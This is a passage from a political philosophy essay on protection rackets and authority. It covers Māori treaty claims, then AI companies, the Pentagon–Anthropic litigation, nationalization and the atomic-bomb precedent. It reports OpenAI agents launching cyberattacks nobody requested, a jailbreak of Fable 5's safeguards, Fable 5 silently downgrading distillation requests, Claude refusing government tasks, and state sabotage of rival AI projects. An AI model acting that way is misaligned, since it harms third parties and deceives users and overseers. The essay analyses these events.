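Those purchases and that war ended long ago, but whether the whole wrong has stopped depends on what the chiefs agreed to. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which the government had set up in 1975 to hear Māori grievances, concluded that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. If the Tribunal was right, the Crown has claimed supreme authority over the chiefs' descendants ever since without the chiefs' agreement. That would be a continuing wrong unless the descendants have accepted that authority, so the first condition can't be settled separately from the fourth.

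The Crown has partly made amends. The Tribunal found that the Crown had acted unconscionably in the South Island and had repeatedly broken the treaty. In 1998 the Crown apologized to Ngāi Tahu and agreed to a settlement that included 170 million New Zealand dollars, or about 5 dollars for each acre it had acquired. Waldron is sceptical of such settlements, though he thinks apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due. He rejects returning control of the land to its original owners. The population is about twenty times larger than in 1840, many families have both Māori and European ancestors, and most people live in cities that didn't exist then.

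Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, accepts that changed circumstances can defeat a claim to restitution (the return of what was taken) but argues that they don't defeat a claim to reparation for the taking. This seems right for New Zealand. A family in Christchurch can keep its house while the state still owes Ngāi Tahu for the land. The settlement of five dollars an acre is easier to defend as a symbol than as full reparation.

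New Zealand's government is answerable to voters and courts, and the Waitangi Tribunal regularly reports against the state that created it. But Parliament can ignore most of the Tribunal's recommendations. Māori have had reserved seats in Parliament since 1867, but they are a minority of voters, so a government can answer to most of its people and still neglect what it owes Māori. They became a minority because of the settlement that followed the treaty. As in the harder version of the waterhole story, the original wrong helped create the situation in which people now judge it.

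Free acceptance is the hardest condition to meet. Most New Zealanders seem to accept their state, but people whose ancestors lost nothing to the Crown can't accept it on behalf of people whose ancestors lost something. Ngāi Tahu accepted the settlement in 1998, but agreeing to compensation isn't the same as agreeing to be governed, and the tribe could negotiate with only one government. Many Māori vote and hold office, while others reject the Crown's sovereignty.

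On these conditions, the state has a good claim to authority over most of its citizens and a weaker claim over Māori who reject its authority. Someone who rejects it should still stop at a red light, for the sake of other drivers.

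## Companies that build dangerous AI and offer to contain it

AI companies don't run courts or collect taxes, and hardly any claim the public has a duty to obey them. But in 2026 several companies that build frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) warned that such systems could do enormous harm, and offered to help contain it. Whether these companies resemble Tilly's racketeer, or have any authority, depends partly on what they asked for.

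### What the companies have claimed

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

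A company can refuse to sell a product without claiming authority, just as a locksmith can keep a master key in his safe without gaining a right to be obeyed. Anthropic didn't claim a right to stop other companies from building similar models. It wrote that no one organization could solve the problem and that an independent body might eventually be the best place for the work. Still, deciding who could use an exceptionally good tool for defending software gave it power over everyone who wanted the tool.

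In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for rules that would also bind the company's rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of agents made by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and said Anthropic would do this whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and speed limits, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

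In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also proposed legislation under which qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could then block a release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

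On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced any way to enforce it.

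| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What a company still decides | Who else can block a release under it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing | Organizations that want access | Who gets its model, and on what terms | Nobody |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether to act on an auditor's report | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposed testing law | Every company with a model above the threshold | Whatever the law leaves open | The government |

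### The charge that it is a racket

Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives well before Mythos. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, accused the company on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns rules meant to benefit the public to its own advantage. A year later Sacks welcomed the White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes him saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which suggests he thought AI posed at least some danger.

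In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's fear is genuine but called the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expected the company to revise them whenever they got in its way. In his view, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the new rules would mostly burden its competitors. Karpf also observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

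Other companies should face that test too. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. By Karpf's standard, OpenAI did better on this point, but it was reportedly also seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors, who presumably want a return too.

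*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricting access to powerful models concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies, whatever their motives. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, but warns that less scrupulous companies could later cite that restriction as a precedent for deciding who may use AI and what answers people get.

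None of these critics has quite described Tilly's racketeer, who produces a danger and charges for the shield against it. Sacks accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, and Karpf accused it of shaping the remedy to suit itself. Anthropic does charge for a shield, though. It offered its partners and other participants up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use, after which Mythos Preview would cost 25 dollars per million tokens (words or pieces of words) read and 125 dollars per million written. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost 3,750 dollars. Anthropic doesn't attack companies that decline to buy, so this isn't extortion. Whether it resembles a racket in any other way depends on where the danger comes from.

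### A real danger that the companies help to make

People with no AI company to promote have the same fears. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both turned to warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left his job at Google to do it. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and now runs an AI company, isn't worried.

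Alexander also shows that Amodei's warnings predate Anthropic. In a recorded debate in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast host he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

This is good evidence against Sacks. People who warned about AI years before they had AI products to sell probably didn't invent the danger to sell those products. A survey of opinions can't establish how large the danger is, but this one makes it very unlikely that the companies made the danger up.

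However, Alexander's evidence concerns whether the threat is real, and Tilly also asked whether it comes from outside the protector. Hinton and Bengio are afraid of what AI companies are building. Alexander's examples include Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". The early warnings even make the companies more answerable for the danger, because Robinson's rule makes liability depend partly on what people foresaw. Amodei foresaw an arms race in 2017 and later, perhaps justifiably, helped found a company that competes in one.

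The danger is more external to the company in some cases than in others. Other people wrote the flawed software that Mythos Preview examined, some of it decades ago, and Anthropic added a cheap way to find the flaws. As long as Anthropic kept the model away from attackers, its partners were preparing mainly for similar models that somebody else would build. That threat is partly external to Anthropic, though less so if Anthropic's success encouraged others to build such models.

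The cyberattacks came from OpenAI's own agents. Basu and Duball both cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had disregarded safety warnings from staff months earlier. If the report is right, OpenAI was also at fault, which the forfeiture argument requires. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic, so he can't treat the problem as one that only his rivals cause.

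### Whether abstaining would leave AI to authoritarian states

Amodei's main defence of building AI is that not building it deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The second reason is a version of the argument that others would have done it anyway, with the added claim that they would have done it worse.

This claim is much more plausible about democratic countries as a group than about Anthropic. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI, Google and Meta would presumably still have built AI, and none of them is an authoritarian power. The claim might justify a democracy in having an AI industry, but it doesn't show that the industry needed any particular company. OpenAI and Google can't rely on it either, since each could have left the work to the others.

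Amodei makes a separate argument for his own company, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that if one company behaves responsibly and succeeds, others will copy it, so the overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. The mechanism is reasonable, but he offers only his own experience as evidence and doesn't compare its effect with the pressure that a strong competitor puts on everyone else to hurry.

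One way to test these arguments is to ask how quickly rivals could match Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. That is about 8 to 14 months after the April announcement. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by 6 to 9 months. If so, an open equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems on their own initiative. This suggests that OpenAI wasn't far behind, though it doesn't prove that its agents were as capable as Mythos Preview.

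So somebody else would probably have built such a model soon. But the existence of a close American rival is poor evidence that abstaining would have left AI to an authoritarian state. To judge that, we would need to know how far behind the best Chinese developers were, and whether they would have moved as fast with no American company to follow.

A short lead also makes it easier to defend building the model but harder to defend relying on restricted access. If rivals would have had a similar model within eight months, Anthropic added fairly little to the danger, but keeping its own model from the public protects people for only eight months. If rivals were five years behind, the restriction would protect people for much longer, but Anthropic would have brought the danger forward by five years. A company can't consistently claim a short lead to defend building a model and a long lead to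 defend restricting access to it. Anthropic mostly avoids this inconsistency, since it presents Glasswing as a way to give defenders a head start.

The forecasts also already include Anthropic's effect on its rivals, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Suppose rivals match Mythos Preview ten months after April but would have needed sixteen months if Anthropic hadn't shown them what was possible. Anthropic would then have brought the danger forward by six months and given its partners ten months to prepare. That could be a good trade, especially if another company would otherwise have built the first such model and released it without warning. But the public had no say in it, and it's hard for anyone outside the companies to check the figures.

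### Who becomes safer

By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Restricting Mythos Preview almost certainly made people safer than releasing it to everyone in April would have. It's less clear that people are safer than if nobody had built such a model, because the flaws still have to be fixed, and Anthropic itself said that checking, reporting and fixing them was now the slow part. If the partners fixed 6,000 of the 10,000 before attackers got similar models, attackers could still find the other 4,000 and any that the partners had missed.

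Analysts at the Stimson Center concluded from the same bottleneck that governments and companies should spend less effort on keeping models away from bad actors and more on stronger defences and faster repairs. These aims compete for money and attention, but they also depend on each other. A restriction that delays bad actors by ten months is much more useful if people spend that time on repairs.

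The gains are also uneven. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But it thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access. The rest benefit when a partner fixes software they use, if they install the update.

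Some partners may gain at their competitors' expense. If a large bank can scan its systems months before a smaller rival can, it enjoys what Lane called protection rent. This advantage follows from choosing a few organizations first, even if nobody intends it, and it gives whoever chooses them something valuable to hand out.

The public's safety also depends on whether a company's safeguards work. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, and that it hadn't developed them and, as far as it knew, neither had anyone else. A week later, according to the Stimson Center, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5, which passed risky requests to a weaker model. Three days after that, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards. The government then imposed export controls,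 and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos altogether.

Anthropic could say that Fable 5 was meant to withhold the dangerous abilities, not make them safe for general use, so the release was consistent with what it had written. But people who relied on the safeguards were trusting Anthropic's judgment that they were good enough, and another company found a flaw in them within days.

### Who agreed to it

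The partners in Glasswing knew what Mythos Preview could do and agreed to Anthropic's terms. They also had reason to fear such models, and in April nobody else was publicly offering anything similar. On the view that only free agreement confers authority, this pressure would undermine their consent if Anthropic had wrongfully caused the fear. That depends on whether Anthropic should have built the model, which is unresolved. Either way, a partner such as Apple can agree only for itself. Its consent may oblige it to keep the model secure, but it doesn't give Anthropic authority over anyone else.

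Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complained that the group Anthropic warned included no labour union, civil society group or AI accountability organization. They founded an alliance of such organizations, so they have an interest in who gets invited, but they also praised Anthropic for warning others and said that more than one of its competitors would probably have just released the model. Including unions or watchdogs would help if they noticed risks that large technology companies preferred to ignore. It wouldn't amount to public consent, because neither a union nor a company like Apple can agree on behalf of people outside it.

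The White House accord has a better claim to public authorization because an elected president signed it. But Congress didn't vote on it, and Trump mainly accepted the companies' promise to police themselves. He justified this by saying that frontier models are so complex that it's hard for outsiders to get into them. That would be a good reason to make the companies teach outsiders how the models work. The accord also lacks authorization from people in other countries, who use much of the same software and didn't elect Trump.

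Legislation would come closest to authorizing these restrictions, and Amodei accepts that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. A company can't authorize itself by asking for a law, but a legislature could authorize a regulator. How strongly a law would support the restrictions' legitimacy depends partly on how it came about. Anthropic said it intended to spend substantial money promoting its proposals on model testing and job losses, and other companies and their critics may campaign too. If the public supported a law mostly because of advertising by the companies it regulates, Williams's critical theory principle would be a reason to give that support less weight.

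### Restricting one's own model and restricting other people's

Anthropic needed no special right to withhold Mythos Preview, because anyone may decline to hand out a dangerous tool and sometimes has a duty to. The restrictions on Fable 5 are harder to judge, because they covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more powerful one. The Stimson Center reports that when a request looked like distillation, Fable 5 at first passed it to a weaker model without notifying the user, although it notified users of every other kind of downgrade. AI researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologized and made these downgrades visible.

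There is a safety reason to restrict distillation, since a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the rule also protects Anthropic from competitors. While the downgrades were hidden, users couldn't tell there was a rule to question. Young's criticism of protectors who ask for trust applies quite directly to hiding them.

A law goes further because it restricts what other people may do. Nozick thought people may stop others from imposing serious risks, but a protector who is just as dangerous as those it stops can't justify being the only one who carries on. Amodei's testing proposal does well by this standard, because Anthropic's models would have to pass the same tests as everyone else's and the government would decide. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. The proposal exempts models below the computing threshold, so it's hard to see it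 as a plan to crush small start-ups. But a newcomer that grew past the threshold would face costs that Anthropic had already learned to bear, so Karpf's suspicion has some basis.

Slowing everyone down together is harder to justify. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That probably makes it easier for companies to agree, but it also means the leader keeps its lead. Suppose one company is eight months ahead of the next, and both agree to work at half speed. The second company will need sixteen months to reach where the first is today.

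Nozick's view implies that not even the strongest group may choose who continues, as with the five armed patrols. A slowdown may still be the safest course, but the company in front shouldn't set the terms, and it may owe the others something. For instance, it could share its safety methods, or stop first and let the others catch up. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. If outsiders confirmed this, it would be useful evidence against Karpf's charge that Anthropic proposes only what benefits it.

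Amodei also admits that some coordination among companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law exists partly because companies that agree to hold back often do so at the public's expense. A legislature could permit an agreement that served safety, and it would have less reason than the companies to preserve their current positions in the race.

These questions apply equally to the other companies. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. If OpenAI or xAI were ahead when a slowdown began, it would gain the same advantage with no better right to it.

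### Outside checks

Amodei suggested METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Karpf expects such arrangements to fail without government enforcement. He argues that evaluators who earn far less than the employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs like theirs, and that evaluators paid equally well by the company's investors won't be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

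The objection about revocation matters most to the question of authority. Access that Anthropic can withdraw is only a favour, like the strongman's revocable concessions to the shopkeepers. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but as Karpf says, banks admit supervisors because the government requires it.

Evaluators would be a much stronger check if a company couldn't dismiss them, forbid them to publish, or hire them soon afterwards. A government could pay them through a levy on every frontier company, so that no evaluator depended on the company it inspected. The public could then learn whether a company had exaggerated a danger or caused one through carelessness. That would help with the suspicions of both Sacks and Karpf, but the evaluators couldn't stop a release. Amodei proposed a power to block releases, which would move the final decision from the companies to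 officials whom voters can indirectly replace. It would also let those officials punish companies they disliked, which the Stimson Center's analysts feared after Anthropic publicly clashed with the government over military uses of its models.

Decisions about access need a separate check. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. In October it launched an expanded programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Applications are fairer than invitations, particularly to small utilities that might be overlooked, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would remove most of the worry about favouritism. It would also need to cover OpenAI's and Google's restricted models, or companies could compete by offering easier terms.

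Courts can deal with harm that has already happened. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, whose plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. That fits Robinson's separation of the two acts, since OpenAI may and should help contain the damage but must also answer for its part in causing it. The auditor that OpenAI promised to work with under the White House accord can tell the company's board that something went wrong, but a court can make the company pay damages.

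## States that build dangerous AI and claim to be the only safe holder

A court can make OpenAI pay damages because the state enforces the court's orders. A state that builds dangerous AI itself is harder to hold to account, since it claims a monopoly on force and can forbid others to build the same AI. If voters elected its government, it has some authorization at home, which no AI company has. But if its AI escapes control, or its army uses the AI as a weapon, many of the victims may be foreigners who never voted for that government.

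No government seems to have claimed by the end of 2026 that it alone could safely hold frontier AI. The United States did claim parts of that authority, and some people wanted it to claim much more. A government that buys frontier AI and urges its companies to outpace foreign rivals helps create the danger, even if it never trains a model. Singh and Reuel argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies strengthen each other's power as well as erode it.

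Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Lawyers still dispute exactly what that principle requires. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives every state the same duty, so it can't show that one state should be the only holder of dangerous AI.

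### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

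*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the federal district court for northern California, describes what followed. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He was therefore treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic still refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, writing that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights.

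Amodei had already said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides disagreed about the narrower question of whether a state that may decide how to fight may also demand a particular company's help and punish it for refusing. A state can have the authority to defend its people without having the authority to force a company to help.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but that the sweeping measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. She noted that the government had barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating immediately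 after the ban and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, replied for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the litigation. He thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. This is a serious point, since a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. But it is a reason to buy from someone else, which the judge had accepted the Pentagon could do.

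A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. He thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block such uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California court had found that the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control, involved the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to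 fix the problem.

The judges in Washington divided mainly over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority held that a company's actions matter regardless of its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warned that a supplier could now become a security risk by openly enforcing its own contract. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

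The litigation shows that the US government, unlike a protection racket, can be sued before judges it must obey. That difference shrinks when judges defer to the government on national security, which is also where a government is most likely to claim exclusive authority. Neither ruling decides who has a moral right to control dangerous AI.

People outside the United States had no part in either case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Anthropic's restrictions also protected foreigners less than Americans. Its ban on mass surveillance covered Americans, while its terms for the Pentagon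 allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. If Anthropic had won on every point, people abroad would have gained mainly the limit on autonomous weapons.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their AI had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and believed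 the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Like the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, these weaknesses are partly external to both the companies and the government. The request also did not amount to a claim to exclusive authority, because the companies could apparently decline it. There is also a good argument for caution, since replacing a widely used code takes years and publishing an attack too early would help criminals.

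The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness known only to the agency and two companies would be useful to it. Foreigners have some reason to worry about this. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through Windows computers and disrupted patient care at hospitals across England. It used a tool widely reported to have been stolen from the NSA, which had kept the flaw secret in order to spy.

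The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy works only for a limited time, and people can judge the custodian by how it uses that time. An agency that wanted to protect everyone would quickly help engineers, including foreign ones, replace the weak codes, while one that mainly wanted an advantage would keep the weaknesses to itself for as long as it could.

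### The case for public ownership and the case against it

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the American journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't be allowed to control. He cited a draft bill that Anthropic promoted. Under the bill, regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman read this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalize smaller harms, but Anthropic was helping to write the standard officials would judge it by.

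Ackerman also complained that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. Whether his remedy would help depends on which is true. If the companies made up the danger, the government should prosecute them and has no safety reason to take them over. If the danger is real, public ownership changes who produces it, but it makes people safer only if the new owner behaves differently.

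Public ownership might reduce the pressure to hurry, since a public owner wouldn't need to please investors and voters could dismiss the officials in charge. Even OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it might be better if the government built human-level AI, according to destinyland in *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But governments have their own motives for hurrying, especially military ones. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), Ackerman called nationalization "a sovereignty question" and proposed using the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use to remove Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Ackerman objects to AI becoming part of the security state, so he would need some way to stop officials from using the seized companies for that purpose.

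Ackerman would also pay the companies' owners nothing, although the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Nozick's principle supports him better, since it requires no compensation for people who lose only the chance to run an unusually dangerous process. But it concerns stopping a dangerous activity, and a government that seized the companies to continue their work would be taking something valuable for itself.

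In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026), Adam Thierer opposed both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks about government stakes in them. Thierer argued that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, at the expense of competition, innovation and free speech. He preferred broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

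His argument about innovation won't persuade people who want AI to advance more slowly. Competition also increases the number of companies producing the danger. Still, soft nationalization has a flaw that should worry Ackerman's side as well. Suppose the government owns half of a company whose new model would earn 20 billion dollars a year in profit. Delaying the release by six months for safety tests would cost the government 5 billion dollars. Critics could then object that the government is judging a danger from which it profits, as they now object to the companies doing.

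Thierer's preferred rules would still leave the state with authority over AI companies, perhaps including the power to forbid a release. The two writers therefore disagree more about state ownership of the technology than about the state's right to govern it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sensibly warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains. A government that inspects every company and builds nothing has great power, but it is much less like Tilly's racketeer than one that builds the most dangerous model itself and bans the rest.

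### Why rivals might sabotage a sole holder

Foreign governments would probably object to a public monopoly even if it were run well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. China could see the data centres from space. Losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, including China, while keeping control of it might let the United States dominate China permanently. The paper concludes that China would try to disable the project before it finished, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one.

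*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how a state could escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI project. The state might begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the training of the rival's model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling systems, and eventually use missiles. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and it could still be sabotaged in the meantime. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

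A "safe holder" can mean a state that keeps control of its AI, or one that also means others no harm. Suppose Chinese officials think an American project has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a 40 percent chance of achieving lasting dominance, and a 40 percent chance of doing neither. Better safety work then cuts the first figure to 5 percent. If the AI that would have escaped now obeys its makers, the second figure rises to 55 percent, and the officials still see a 60 percent chance of an outcome they can't accept. They should welcome the change if an escape could kill everyone, but it gives them little reason to leave the project alone.

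By claiming sole custody, a state could therefore create some of the danger it promises to contain. Its citizens would live near targets, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities. Hobbes's test would also count against the claim, since a ruler who can't protect the project can't use it to protect his subjects.

It is less clear that deterrence would work. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable enough that an attack could pass for an ordinary failure. That makes sabotage easier, but a state that blames a bug for its failed project has not been deterred from trying again. Rivals must also distinguish a project aimed at dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots, and the security dilemma gives frightened governments a reason to assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems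 that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, but their own plan needs some of the verification methods they say are missing.

Deterrence doesn't give anyone a right to rule, even when it works. If two strongmen keep the peace for years because each can burn down the other's house, a shopkeeper who lives near them doesn't owe either of them anything for that peace.

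### The atomic bomb as a precedent

After 1945 the United States was briefly the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give up that position. On June 14, 1946, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon. Inspectors would look for secret work, and no country could use its veto at the United Nations to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

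Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out most of the controls. Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and would have to trust them to disarm later. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm without a reliable way to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, and the Soviet Union did have one. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

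Baruch's offer was much better than a racketeer's usual offer because it included giving up the weapons. But it set no date for American disarmament, and the United States kept testing bombs during the talks over who could safely hold them. In July 1946 it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, after moving the 167 inhabitants, who had no seat in the talks, to another island.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep nuclear weapons for the time being. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire such weapons. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

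This bargain is more than a racket, because the states without weapons also used it to protect themselves from one another. Each gained when its neighbours promised not to build a bomb. They signed the treaty, and any of them may leave with three months' notice. But the five nuclear powers were asking others to trust them with a danger they had produced and were still producing.

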